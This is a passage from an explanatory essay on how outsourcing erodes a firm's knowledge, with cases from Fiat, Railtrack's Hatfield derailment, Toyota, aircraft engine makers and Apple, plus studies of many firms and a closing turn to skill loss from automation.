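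The answers depended on the type of car. Fiat developed the suspension itself for sports cars, whose buyers care about how a car drives, but not for small, economical cars. The safety system's place in the grid is odd, because Zirpoli and Becker list safety among the qualities customers value most.

### Designing one car in order to supervise the next

Even with these priorities, Fiat had too few engineers to design the most important systems of every new car, so it chose one model in each market segment as a template and took charge of designing all of that car's key systems. Later models in the same segment, which Fiat called derivatives, reused the template's solutions, sometimes scaled up or down. Fiat could leave all the work of developing a derivative to an outside engineering firm.

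Fiat had previously outsourced the same parts on every project, so its engineers never designed a dashboard. Under the new system, they would sometimes design such parts themselves and could then supervise suppliers' work on later cars. For crash safety, the engineers would work out on the template how a small car's chassis, bonnet, engine, seats, airbags and belts should interact. Suppliers would then start from that layout when developing later small cars.

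Suppliers also worked on the templates, under a new type of contract that paid them to teach Fiat's engineers specific things instead of paying for engineering hours or a finished design. This was an unusually direct attempt to turn Fiat's dependence on suppliers for knowledge back into dependence for capacity.

In 2003, Becker and Zirpoli suggested that companies could protect their knowledge through shadow engineering, in which their own engineers stay involved in the same work as the supplier's. Fiat went further, because its templates were cars that customers could buy, and its engineers were responsible for how those cars performed. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review gives reasons to doubt that shadow engineering is enough to keep knowledge of components up to date. It relies partly on a study of comic books, which found that people need a deep understanding of different kinds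 of knowledge to combine them, not just exposure to them. Creating comic books is very different from designing cars, but the finding agrees with what Fiat's managers said about their project teams.

### What improved, and how much the new system explains

The results looked impressive. Becker and Zirpoli report that Fiat cut the development time of some projects from 26 months to 18 or 15, and the number of prototypes for a new car from 215 to 24 in ten years. Zirpoli and Becker add that the Fiat Bravo took 18 months to develop, eight fewer than the Stilo, an earlier car in the same segment.

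The comparison between the Bravo and the Stilo is weaker than it looks. Zirpoli and Becker treat the Stilo as the template for the Bravo, but Fiat launched the Stilo in 2001, when suppliers still did most of the design, and adopted the new system four years later. Fiat's engineers could also build on the Stilo when they developed the Bravo, which should have saved time whether or not they had become more skilled.

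Fiat also used computer simulation to reduce the need for prototypes, though Becker and Zirpoli argue that simulation worked well for derivatives because engineers had already tested the systems thoroughly on a template. Fiat also planned to go from 19 vehicle platforms in 2006 to 6 in 2012 so that more models could share parts, which would save money even if nobody learned anything.

It is also unclear how far Fiat recovered without bringing work back in-house. Zirpoli and Becker say it recovered without doing so, and present this as the main novelty of the case. But in 2011, Becker and Zirpoli wrote that Fiat had hired people with the missing skills, moved staff between its research centres, its engineering department and Magneti Marelli, and cut the outsourced share of the design and engineering of new systems from 85 percent to about 50 percent. That is a lot of insourcing. The template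 system may have reduced how much Fiat needed, but the study can't separate the system's effect from that of the insourcing.

The evidence that skills returned comes mostly from the managers who introduced the system. The chief technology officer said in 2007 that the engineers on template projects knew more about components than the average Fiat engineer, but he did not compare them with engineers elsewhere in the industry. Becker and Zirpoli also found that Fiat could now write better specifications and control its purchasing costs more closely. These abilities are on the lower rungs of Fine and Whitney's ladder, and their return suggests that a company can regain at least some of the skills it has given up.

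### Other causes of Fiat's difficulties

Fiat had other problems in these years besides outsourcing. Its range of models was shrinking while other carmakers were opening up new market segments. It reorganised product development in 1991 and 1996 and changed its internal structure again in 2002. In 2000 it formed an alliance with General Motors, and the two companies merged their purchasing in Europe and Latin America, along with the design and production of engines and transmissions. This left Fiat without a purchasing division of its own and moved engines, one of the few technologies it had kept, into a shared company. Any of these changes could have delayed projects or hurt sales. The managers who explained the failure in 2006 had also just replaced the old strategy, so they had some reason to blame it.

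Becker and Zirpoli's long access to Fiat let them see how problems arose inside individual projects, which company histories like those of Emerson and Philips rarely show. But they chose Fiat partly because it was an extreme case, and they did not follow a similar carmaker that outsourced less. One company's experience can't establish how much design a firm can safely outsource. According to their article *The limits of design and engineering outsourcing* (2011), no one had yet answered that question satisfactorily.

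They also studied the outsourcing of design, not manufacturing. Fiat's experience suggests that engineers need to design a system from time to time if they are to specify and check it well. Hart-Smith believed that they also need to make it, but Fiat's experience doesn't show whether he was right.

The template system has its own drawbacks. Derivatives can become outdated because they keep technical solutions that Fiat chose years earlier, and handing a template to a supplier makes the template easier for others to copy. The system also depends on occasional practice being enough. Becker and Zirpoli say that people must do the work to learn, "but not always", and they don't establish how often. The Giulietta replaced the Stilo as the template for its segment after about ten years. If new templates within a segment come that far apart, engineers would have to move between segments to stay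 in practice.

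## Railtrack's loss of knowledge about its own track

When projects ran late and over budget, Fiat's managers found out what their engineers no longer knew. Railtrack, which owned Britain's main railway network from 1994 to 2002, had a similar gap in its knowledge, but this became widely known only after a rail broke under an express train and four people died. Railtrack lacked the ability to oversee the work it paid for. None of its contractors became a rival, since no other company could sell access to the same track.

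### How privatisation divided the work

British Rail, the state railway, had run the trains and maintained the track. From April 1994 the government divided it into about 100 organisations. Railtrack got the track, signalling, bridges and most stations, while other companies ran the trains. The government floated Railtrack on the stock market in 1996.

The people who maintained the track went to outside contractors. The government grouped them into seven units and sold these to six companies, according to Hope, who interviewed the senior railway manager Iain Coucher for Railway Gazette in 2004. In September 1995 the contractors signed 35 maintenance contracts, each covering one part of the country. Separate contracts covered renewal, the replacement of worn-out track.

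Most of British Rail's engineering records also went to the contractors, along with its systems for managing maintenance. Railtrack kept very little engineering expertise because the plan assumed that the contractors would make most decisions and monitor their own work. Railtrack would judge them by broad results, such as the minutes of delay they caused. It therefore started with little ability to verify work, a skill that Fine and Whitney counted among the minimum any buyer needs.

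This was a single political decision that Railtrack's managers inherited. Railtrack had never maintained track with its own workforce, so unlike Dell, it did not hand the work over in a series of profitable steps.

The contractors gradually lost the knowledge that had passed to them, though. Their contracts paid a lump sum that shrank over time, because Railtrack assumed private firms could cut costs by 30 percent. For several years Railtrack seemed to be making large savings. But by 1997 or 1998 the contractors were losing money, and they cut their combined workforce from about 18,000 to about 12,000 by 1999. Coucher told Hope that the industry lost a great deal of experience this way, and that the contractors later had to add staff back.

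Railtrack and its contractors also argued about old track. A contractor paid a lump sum would say that a stretch could no longer be maintained and that Railtrack should pay to renew it. Railtrack's staff would answer that it could still be maintained, but Hope writes that they did so without "knowing what the condition really was".

When the contracts came up for renewal around 1999, the contractors based their bids on their actual costs, and prices jumped. In many areas Railtrack switched to paying the contractors' costs plus a margin, and took on the risk of penalties itself. Costs rose quickly, and Coucher says performance fell in the summer of 2000 because the contractors no longer had a reason to hurry. He was defending his own decision to end the contracts, so his account is not neutral.

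### The broken rail at Hatfield

On 17 October 2000, an express from London to Leeds derailed at about 115 miles per hour on a curve south of Hatfield. The buffet car hit two of the structures that hold up the overhead wires, and four people died. More than 70 others were injured. The outer rail of the curve had broken. Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack?* points out that, unusually, it had broken into pieces instead of snapping in one place.

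The cause was rolling contact fatigue, in which the repeated load of passing wheels starts many small cracks in the surface of a rail. At Hatfield the cracks were at the gauge corner, the upper inside edge of the rail. Kemp explains in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that such a crack grows slowly through the hard outer layer of the steel. When it reaches the core, it changes direction and spreads much faster, until the rail fractures. Inspectors therefore have to find the cracks, and someone has to act on them, during the slow stage.

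British Rail's research centre had studied the problem in the 1970s, and a letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's specification for the line did not guard against it well enough. The industry's own inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had known of cracks two years before the derailment, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*. Two months before the accident, the rail regulator, Tom Winsor, expressed alarm at the rising number of broken rails and criticised Railtrack for tolerating "large numbers of defects", according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*.

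People also knew that this rail was defective. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* reports that the defects were discovered 11 months before the crash, while news coverage of the court case said 21 months. The same coverage said that a replacement rail had been lying beside the track for six months.

*Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (Health and Safety Commission, 2002) gives the interim findings of the independent board that oversaw the official investigation. The board concluded that the train had travelled at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as being in poor condition. Either the rail should have been replaced or the trains should have been going more slowly. The defect had been found, but between them Railtrack and the contractor either failed to recognise how urgent it was or failed to make sure that somebody dealt with it.

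The contractor, Balfour Beatty, was responsible for inspecting and maintaining the rail, and Railtrack was responsible for managing Balfour Beatty. The final official report of 2006, quoted by Kemp, found that both had failed. According to The Independent's *Balfour Beatty fined £10m for Hatfield disaster*, the judge considered Balfour Beatty "two or three times" as culpable as Railtrack. He fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Railtrack's successor £3.5 million. Taylor's (2006) *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m* reported that the Court of Appeal later reduced Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million because the gap between the two fines was too great. The trial judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the individual managers.

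The company with most of the maintenance knowledge thus received most of the blame, so Railtrack's ignorance can't be the whole explanation. But a more knowledgeable owner would have been better able to notice that its contractor was failing. The 2006 report found possible gaps in the training of the Railtrack staff who audited the work. The zone's compliance and engineering manager said he could not follow discussions of track work at one site because they were too technical. The zone's quality standards manager told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although his job description required excellent knowledge of both. A manager without that knowledge can check that a contractor has filled in its forms but can't judge whether a cracked rail can wait another six months.

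The board's recommendations suggest how little Railtrack knew about its track and its contractors' work. The board wanted Railtrack to start installing systems that would give it access to basic information, such as the number of track defects and whether contractors had carried out their planned inspections on foot. Railtrack was to be able to keep this information when it changed contractors. The board also wanted Railtrack to judge contractors more by watching the work and examining the results, and to be able to send them urgent safety information without first amending a contract. It published these recommendations in August 2002, almost two years after the derailment.

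Kemp argues that the official inquiry concentrated too much on maintenance. Over several decades trains had become heavier and more powerful, with stiffer suspension that put more strain on the rails in curves. Many of the devices that grease the wheels on curves had stopped working, and privatisation had left it unclear who should look after them. British Rail had also neglected rolling contact fatigue, which it never mentioned in its specifications for new trains. Kemp had been engineering director of the company that designed the express's locomotive, so he had an interest in spreading the blame widely. If he is right, Railtrack was trying to manage with less expertise than British Rail had used at a time when it needed more.

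### What the speed restrictions revealed

After the derailment, Railtrack did not know how many other rails might break in the same way. It imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions across the network and began an expensive national programme to replace track. Timetables collapsed, and the disruption lasted more than a year. By one estimate, the train companies lost 19 percent of their revenue in the year after the crash.

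Because Railtrack lacked good records of its track, it had to slow trains wherever it could not be sure the track was sound, rather than mainly at the worst places. This caused delays, and Railtrack had to pay compensation. The board later told it to build a database showing the condition of the rail throughout the network, with a deadline for every repair.

Railtrack's ignorance did not cause all of the restrictions. Days after the crash, the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, said that this kind of cracking was "yet to be fully understood", according to The Independent's *Experts say they don't understand cause of accident*. Even a more expert owner might have slowed its trains while engineers worked out which cracks were dangerous. A ministerial answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, shows that by January 2001 the regulator was satisfied with the measures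 Railtrack had taken. The restrictions were reasonable for a company in Railtrack's position, but with better records it could probably have avoided many of them or lifted them sooner.

### Bringing maintenance back in-house

The cost of the repairs and disruption, together with an overrun on the upgrade of the London to Glasgow line, left Railtrack dependent on more public money. The government put it into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001. Network Rail, a new company that paid no dividends, replaced it a year later. Before then, in May 2002, another train derailed at Potters Bar when a set of points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another) shifted under it. Seven people died, and public doubts about the use of contractors grew.

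Network Rail at first planned to keep contractors in 15 areas, while making the important decisions itself, and to employ the workforce directly in three others. The first of these three was around Reading, where more than 400 people transferred in June 2003. Network Rail was spending £1.2 billion a year on maintenance, and its chief executive, John Armitt, said in The Independent's *Network Rail takes direct control of maintenance work* that his main aim in Reading was to understand where the money was going. Network Rail wanted to do some of the work itself so that it could judge the price of the rest, much as the Andersons advised firms to make a small share of their own parts.

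In October 2003 Network Rail decided to take back all routine maintenance, while renewals stayed with contractors. It completed the transfer in July 2004, nine years after the first contracts began, and about 16,000 people moved to Network Rail. Personnel Today reports that the company also took over a network of training centres and almost 600 depots.

The change took only nine months after the decision because most of the workers moved to Network Rail. All but one of the people in the Reading contract transferred, as did all but 14 of the 3,250 who worked for the contractor Jarvis. Like Boeing with the Wichita plant, Network Rail could recover the ability quickly because people elsewhere still had it. If the contractors had kept cutting their workforce as they did before 1999, Network Rail would have had less to recover.

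The effect on costs is less clear. In 2003–04 maintenance cost £1.32 billion, 50 percent more in real terms than in 1995–96, although Railtrack had expected to save 30 percent. Part of the increase paid for more frequent inspections and for repairs that Railtrack had put off, so it doesn't measure the cost of outsourcing alone. The government told Parliament that Network Rail's changes would contribute to savings of up to £300 million a year within three years (Hansard, 2003). The regulator wanted costs to fall by 31 percent over five years. These were targets, and *Building* reported at the time that critics doubted the promised savings.

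In early results from Reading, delays over 24 weeks fell by 38 percent from the year before, about twice the improvement elsewhere. Coucher admitted that not all of the improvement came from employing the workers directly.

### Safety before and after

Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway as a whole less safe. He looked at almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003, together with the most important non-fatal train accidents, and compared the privatised railway's record with what the decades-long fall in accidents under British Rail would have predicted. There were fewer accidents than predicted in every class. Deaths in collisions and derailments were higher than predicted, but only because of one very severe collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999.

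This is strong evidence against the popular belief that privatisation made rail travel more deadly. It is weaker evidence about Railtrack's knowledge of its track, because most of the accidents in such figures have little to do with the condition of the rails. Better signals or stronger carriages can improve overall safety while the number of broken rails goes up. Nobody can know how British Rail would have done in the same years, though one person interviewed by BBC News thought its safety improvements might even have sped up as technology got better.

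Safety continued to improve under Network Rail. *Remembering Hatfield*, by the rail industry's safety body RSSB, puts broken rails at about 150 a year over a recent eight-year period, compared with a 40-year average of 750. RSSB attributes the improvement partly to closer monitoring and better cooperation between companies. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns in the twelve years to the end of 2019. A derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland ended that run in August 2020. Network Rail also spent far more public money than British Rail or Railtrack had, much of it on replacing and grinding rails, so bringing maintenance in-house can't explain all of the improvement.

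### The intelligent customer

Railtrack failed to be what British engineers and regulators call an "intelligent customer", an organisation that uses contractors to do the work but keeps enough expertise of its own to decide what work it needs, supervise it and judge the result.

Coucher's experience suggests that this can work. In East Anglia, Network Rail left inspection and routine repairs to a contractor but decided what to renew and which jobs came first. He called the performance there outstanding and said the track was recovering well. Even after deciding to end the contracts, he told Hope that there was "nothing wrong with the outsourced maintenance philosophy", as long as the owner specified the work in more detail and made more of the decisions. He also thought a company should outsource only what already runs smoothly, never a problem it hopes a contractor will solve. He ended the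 contracts because he did not believe Network Rail could standardise and automate maintenance across the country without direct control.

Direct control of maintenance did not guarantee expertise. In February 2007 a train derailed on badly maintained points at Grayrigg in Cumbria, killing one passenger, according to RAIB's *Report 20/2008* (2008). Network Rail's own staff had missed an inspection. According to SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*, investigators found that the company had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, inspect and maintain one of the parts that held the points together.

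In January 2013 another train derailed, on a tight curve at Liverpool Street station in London, because the fixings that held the rails had deteriorated. By then, Network Rail employed both the local maintenance managers and the more senior staff. RAIB (2014) found that the local managers did not know enough to recognise the extra risk of a curve like that, and that the senior staff had not realised this.

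## Firms that outsourced and kept their knowledge, and what studies of many firms find

At Liverpool Street, Network Rail employed the people who looked after the track, and they still didn't know enough about it. A company can also buy most of what goes into its products and still have engineers who understand what they are buying. Toyota is the standard example. Fine and Whitney wrote in the mid-1990s that Toyota designed and made virtually all of its engines. It also designed all of its transmissions, but other firms made about 70 percent of them. Suppliers both designed and made its electronics.

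Toyota depended on its transmission suppliers only for capacity. It still made about 30 percent of its transmissions, so its engineers could compare a supplier's price and quality with their own. In electronics it depended on suppliers, above all Nippondenso (now Denso), for knowledge. When Fine and Whitney interviewed people in Toyota City in May 1994, Toyota seemed to be changing this by building its own electronics skills, because electronics made up a growing share of a car's value and affected more of its design. Fiat reached a similar conclusion about its components only after years of late and expensive projects.

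In 2020 Toyota moved its in-house production of electronic components to Denso. But Toyota is Denso's largest shareholder, which gives it more influence than an ordinary customer has.

Toyota also varied how much detail it gave suppliers. It gave trusted suppliers of whole subsystems a range of design goals and let them work out the rest, an arrangement known as "black box" buying. It gave new suppliers, and those that made simpler parts, detailed drawings and specifications. Fine and Whitney cite research by Takahiro Fujimoto, who found several cases in which Toyota spent 20 years developing a supplier before it could buy most of an item as a black box. Toyota never bought some items this way, however good the supplier, because they were too closely connected with the rest of the car. Boeing, by contrast, gave many of its 787 suppliers looser specifications all at once.

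### Making the machines that make the product

Toyota bought most of its car parts but made much of its own manufacturing equipment and wrote much of its own design software. American carmakers tended to do the reverse. Fine and Whitney sum up the American attitude as "Our business is cars, not robots."

A company that builds its own machines knows what they can do, so its product designers can plan around them. It can also learn from a new machine before anyone else has it. Honda used new engine-machining equipment for a year in its Japanese plants and another year in its American plants before offering it for sale. Fine and Whitney thought this kept competitors about three years behind. Toshiba's semiconductor business had about ten times as many experts in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, as an American business of similar size. Toshiba built advanced lithography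 machines for its own research before it could buy similar ones.

This kind of knowledge is expensive to keep, and Fine and Whitney were not sure it was always worth the money. Japanese companies sometimes seemed to redevelop what already existed or to build ordinary machines. By July 1994, when money was tight, Toyota appeared interested in buying some of its equipment from outside. Fine and Whitney thought Toyota had probably kept this work because it could not separate the equipment cleanly from the rest of its production, but they acknowledged that it might have been missing a chance to save money.

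### Aircraft engines

Toyota is a single, unusually successful company that differs from its competitors in many ways. The makers of large aircraft engines allow a closer comparison, because three companies with similar products held about 90 percent of the market. *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) argues from this industry that companies with complex products need to know more than they make. One reason is that the technologies in a product develop at different speeds, so an improvement in one part can create a problem in another. The other is that parts sometimes affect each other in ways nobody predicted.

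Prencipe's *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (2004) presents two case studies from the same research, one on the engine's digital control system, whose technology changed quickly, and one on the external gearbox, whose technology had barely changed in twenty years. Prencipe carried out 27 interviews and analysed patents from 1977 to 1996. He called the three engine makers Company A, Company B and Company C.

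Early engine control systems were mechanical and hydraulic. When digital electronics replaced these, the control system took over many of the pilot's tasks and became what Prencipe calls the brain of the engine. Company C had always bought its control systems from independent suppliers and knew little about electronics. It was slower than its competitors to notice what the new technology could do, and then had trouble fitting it into its engines. It responded by hiring and training its own specialists, and in 1990 it set up long-term research partnerships with universities. It eventually caught up without buying a supplier or making the hardware itself.

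Company C's patents show how far this knowledge went. The head of engine control systems at one of the large engine makers sorted them by whether they described the arrangement of the whole system, the arrangement of a subsystem, what the system does, or the physical parts. Company C had more patents on the overall arrangement than its two competitors. It also had many on what the system does and some on the physical parts, although it made none of those parts. Its engineers needed this understanding to specify, assess and test what they bought.

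This doesn't seem to settle Fine and Whitney's question about whether people can learn to check work they never do, because Company C did some of the work itself. Its engineers defined the requirements for the control system and wrote the core software that governs the engine, and left the hardware and the less critical software to suppliers. Prencipe adds that an engine maker might only define the requirements on one engine and then do most of the development on the next, to keep its skills. Fiat's template cars served much the same purpose.

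### The gearbox that seemed safe to outsource

The external gearbox looked much easier to outsource. Engineers understood it well, its connections to the engine were simple, and specialist suppliers were very good at making it. Under Fine and Whitney's scheme, it separated cleanly from the rest of the product. The engine makers outsourced both its design and its production, and this worked for years.

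In the 1990s the three companies developed much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777. They were so large that the gearbox and the rest of the engine affected each other in new ways. Two of the three companies had trouble with bearings. In one case the bearings seized because they got too little oil, and two Hong Kong airlines had to ground their Airbus A330s. In the other, an airline suspended transatlantic flights after detectors found debris from the bearings.

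| | Gearbox for the new large engines | Digital control system |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | Bought from a partner that shared the programme's risk and revenue; had problems | Made in-house at first; sold its supplier in 1996 but kept the overall design and integration |
| **Company B** | Made by a supplier within the same group; performed well | Made by a supplier within the same group |
| **Company C** | Bought under an ordinary contract; had problems | Always bought; fell behind, then built up its own knowledge and caught up |

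Company C's technical director told Prencipe, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" Company A had the same problem, although it had a much closer relationship with its supplier and the two companies' engineers worked in the same place. Prencipe concluded that even in a partnership, the buyer needs some minimum of knowledge.

Company C did well with its electronics and badly with its gearbox, so a general decline can't explain both results. Its managers invested in knowledge of the electronics because they could see that the technology was changing, and let their knowledge of the gearbox fade because that technology was stable. The gearbox then became difficult because the engine around it changed.

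Prencipe also tried to measure the loss of knowledge with patents. For each company he calculated an index of specialisation:

index = (company's share of the industry's gearbox patents) ÷ (company's share of all the industry's patents)

A company with 30 percent of the gearbox patents and 20 percent of all patents would score 1.5, meaning it specialises in gearboxes more than its competitors do. A score below 1 means it specialises in them less. Between 1987 and 1996 Company B's score rose and Company C's fell below 1, as one would expect if Company C was losing knowledge. Company A's score was already below 1 and stayed about the same, so the index suggests little interest in gearboxes but doesn't show a loss of knowledge.

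The index also counts the patents of suppliers that an engine maker owned, so Company B's score partly reflects who owned its gearbox maker. The comparison is based on only three engines. Bearings can fail for many reasons, and Company B may have been lucky. The technical director's remark is stronger evidence than the patents, because he was admitting his own company's failure.

Makers of computer disk drives faced a similar change. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) retells the case of Fujitsu from work by Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki. While disk drives were modular, Fujitsu bought many components from outside, as its competitors did, but it kept investing in research on components, materials and the system as a whole. When a new kind of magnetic head made the parts of a drive depend closely on one another again, Fujitsu handled the change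 better than its competitors, which had organised themselves around separate parts and no longer understood the whole drive.

Brusoni and Prencipe concluded that a company makes two decisions when it outsources a component, one about who will make it and one about who will understand it. Other researchers disagreed, arguing that once engineers have fully specified how the parts connect, knowledge can be divided up as the product is, and a company can specialise in combining parts that it doesn't understand. Dell did roughly that, and it worked for as long as the standards for personal computers stayed fixed. For aircraft engines, the trend seems to support Brusoni and Prencipe's view. Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025) report that the technologies in an engine have become more complex and more dependent on one another. They suggest that the companies that coordinate the work now need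 an even wider range of knowledge than other firms in the industry.

### Apple and the cost of staying involved

Apple is the largest company today that makes almost nothing itself. It closed or sold most of its factories around the turn of the century, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn now assemble its phones and computers. But it designs the products and their main processors, and it owns much of the specialised machinery in its suppliers' plants. Its engineers spend long periods in those plants, working out with the suppliers how to mass-produce each new part.

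This resembles what the Japanese customer did for its half shafts, except that Apple has no comparable factory at home and its engineers get their practice in other companies' factories. If Hart-Smith was right that people must take part in production to specify it well, Apple's approach suggests that their company may not need to own the production line.

Apple has also had to acquire knowledge it lacked. It bought modems, the chips that connect its phones to mobile networks, mainly from Qualcomm, with which it had a long legal fight. In 2019 it agreed to buy most of Intel's phone modem business for $1 billion, and experienced engineers came with the purchase. The first iPhone with an Apple modem went on sale in 2025. Even with so much money and those engineers, Apple took more than five years to reduce its dependence on outside knowledge.

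The objection to Apple's approach is that its engineers teach suppliers while supervising them. In his 2025 book *Apple in China*, the journalist Patrick McGee argued that Apple trained and equipped the Chinese electronics industry on an enormous scale, and that Chinese phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi benefited because they could use the same suppliers and workers. Apple's main assemblers did not follow Asus and build major phone brands of their own.

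It is hard to say how much this hurt Apple. Chinese phone makers also did their own research and learned from other customers, and China would have had a large electronics industry without Apple. Still, a company that keeps its engineers close to its suppliers protects its ability to judge their work, but it also makes the suppliers more skilled, and they can sell that skill to other companies.

Toyota, Company C and Apple all continued to pay people to understand work they had handed to others, even when those people seemed to duplicate what a supplier already did. Their methods were not all the same. Toyota made some of its own transmissions, which gave it a second source as well as practice. Company C made no control hardware, so it relied on specialists who could test what it bought. Apple divides its assembly among several companies, including Pegatron, the former manufacturing arm of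 Asus, and Luxshare, a Chinese firm. Having several suppliers protects a customer from being overcharged or cut off, but does little for its knowledge. Railtrack had several maintenance contractors and still could not tell whether its rails were safe.

### What studies of many firms find

Unlike company histories, studies of many firms include ordinary companies that nobody would write a book about.

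Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, used a survey and archival data to study how banks were affected by outsourcing their internet banking technology rather than developing it themselves. She was interested in the banks' integrative capabilities, meaning their capacity to use a new technology, fit it into their existing work and build on it. She expected banks that outsourced more to learn less by doing, invest less of their own money and make less use of know-how that is hard to write down. She found that outsourcing hurt the banks' later performance, though less so in banks that already had experience with a related technology.

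That last result fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument about prior knowledge. It also suggests that the same contract can harm one firm but not another. An inexperienced bank may feel the greatest need to outsource and also be the most harmed by it.

Reitzig and Wagner (2010), in *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, studied how about 500 firms filed patents and defended them in court over 20 years. Firms that outsourced more of their filing did worse in litigation. A likely explanation is that people who write a patent application learn what is new about the invention, where its legal protection is weak and what competitors have already patented. If an outside law firm does this work, the company receives the patent but less of the understanding it will need in a dispute years later.

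Vermeulen (2010), in *Hidden costs of outsourcing*, used the study to warn managers that they may not realise which skills they will need in a later activity. He was Reitzig's colleague at London Business School, so his account is a friendly one, but the point matters for decisions made one step at a time. A manager comparing an outside lawyer's fee with the cost of filing in-house would also have to include the effect on future lawsuits, which appears in another budget, if at all.

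Studies of R&D outsourcing give a more favourable picture. Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, followed a panel of innovating firms in Germany. They expected outsourcing to bring firms new knowledge, but also to dilute the resources that set them apart, weaken their ability to combine knowledge and take up their managers' attention. They found that firms' innovation performance improved as they outsourced more R&D, up to a point, and then got worse. Kotabe, Mol and colleagues had described the same inverted U for market share.

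The high point varied between firms. Those that did more of their own research, or worked formally with a wider range of partners, got more out of what they outsourced. An earlier version of the research, Grimpe and Kaiser's *Gains and Pains from Contract Research*, described internal and external research as complements, meaning that spending more on one raises the return on the other.

A simple equation shows how these findings fit together. Let *x* be the amount of research a firm outsources, *r* the amount it does itself, and *a*, *b* and *c* positive numbers. Suppose that outsourcing contributes this much to the firm's innovation:

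*ax* − *bx*² + *cxr*

The first term is the knowledge gained from outside. The second is the cost in attention and lost skill, which grows faster than the gain. The third is the extra benefit from having researchers who can use what arrives. The contribution is greatest when

*x* = (*a* + *cr*) ÷ 2*b*

so a firm that does more research itself can outsource more before it starts to lose by it. If the firm closes its own laboratories to pay for outside research, *r* falls and the safe amount of outsourcing falls with it. A firm could therefore pass the high point even if it never signed another contract. The equation is only an illustration, and the real numbers would differ between industries. But it shows why adding outside research to a healthy laboratory can help a firm, while using outside research to replace the laboratory can hurt it.

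Firms also seem to choose fairly sensibly what to outsource, at least in the drug industry. In *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries*, Azoulay used project-level data to study which clinical trials drug companies gave to contractors. Companies were more likely to outsource the coordination of trials that mainly involved collecting data, and to keep trials that depended on knowledge with their own teams. Azoulay attributes this choice to how each organisation rewards its people. A contractor can offer strong rewards for a narrow set of tasks that are easy to monitor. A drug company pays its own people more evenly and relies on managers' judgement of their work, which suits tasks whose results are harder to measure.

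These managers deliberately outsourced the work they could check and kept the work they expected to learn from. This rule is more precise than Quinn and Hilmer's advice to keep the "core", because managers can ask of any task how well they could measure an outsider's work on it. That test would have favored keeping Fiat's crash safety work in-house, because an outsider's work on it would have been hard to measure.

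### Why famous cases overstate the risk

People tell the stories of Dell, Boeing and Railtrack because something went wrong. A firm that outsourced heavily and then had thirty uneventful years doesn't become a business-school case. This selection can mislead. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 firms that outsource heavily collapse within twenty years, compared with 40 out of every 1,000 that keep their work in-house. An author looking for examples of outsourcing followed by collapse would find 50, but at most 10 of those collapses would be due to outsourcing, and 950 of the 1,000 firms that outsourced would still be in business.

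The stories can't show how many firms outsourced without trouble, or how many similar firms failed without outsourcing. Zenith, for example, kept its television factories and still went bankrupt, but people rarely cite it as a warning against making things in-house.

Firms that do badly after outsourcing may also have been in trouble beforehand. Such firms have strong reasons to outsource, because they need cash, can't afford new equipment or, like Emerson, Philips and Sony, have uncompetitive factories. If weak firms outsource more, firms that outsource will on average do worse afterwards than firms that don't, even if outsourcing does no harm. Similarly, people who have just seen a doctor are on average sicker than people who haven't.

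Studies of many firms reduce this problem but don't remove it. A bank with few good technical staff has more reason to outsource its internet services, and it might also do badly online no matter who built them. Unless a researcher measures and allows for that weakness, part of its effect will look like an effect of outsourcing. Following the same firms for several years, as Grimpe and Kaiser did, helps account for differences between firms that stay constant, such as their industry, but it helps less if a firm runs into trouble and outsources in the same year.

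In Reitzig and Wagner's study, losing a lawsuit can't be the reason a company outsourced the filing of the disputed patent, because companies file patents before anyone can dispute them, often many years before. A company that doesn't care much about patents could still outsource the filing and then put little effort into the lawsuit. But the link between the two tasks is specific enough that a general decline of the company is a less likely explanation here than it is for Emerson or Philips.

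Some other errors make outsourcing look better than it is. If managers mostly outsource work they can easily check, as Azoulay found, the average result will look better than the result of outsourcing other work. A manager who relied on that average when outsourcing a task like Fiat's crash safety could get a much worse result than expected. Surveys may also miss firms that lost their skills and disappeared.

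The well-known successes, like the well-known failures, are limited as evidence because they were chosen for their outcomes. Fine and Whitney studied Toyota because it was very good at designing and making cars, and they said they did not know whether companies that kept different kinds of work in-house could do as well in the long run. Other companies may have made their own robots, trained their suppliers for decades and still failed. The study of engine makers is better in this respect because it covered all three large firms in the market, including the two that had trouble with their gearboxes.

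## An accounting firm and endoscopy clinics that lost skills to software

In the cases so far, the work went to people at another company, who got the practice that the buyer's employees lost. Work can also go to a machine. Skill erosion is the decline in people's ability to do a task that a machine now does for them.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Frimpong (2026) summarises it in *AI Debris*, people who no longer do the routine work may be badly prepared to step in when they have to. Engineers automate a task partly because people make mistakes, but still expect people to take over when the machine fails. Those moments tend to be the hardest part of the job, and the operators now get little practice at the easier parts.

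### An accounting firm and its fixed assets

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of skill loss to software in an office. It covers a Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees, called AccComp in the paper. One of the firm's units did accounting that other companies had outsourced, and those clients relied on AccComp's accountants to understand the work.

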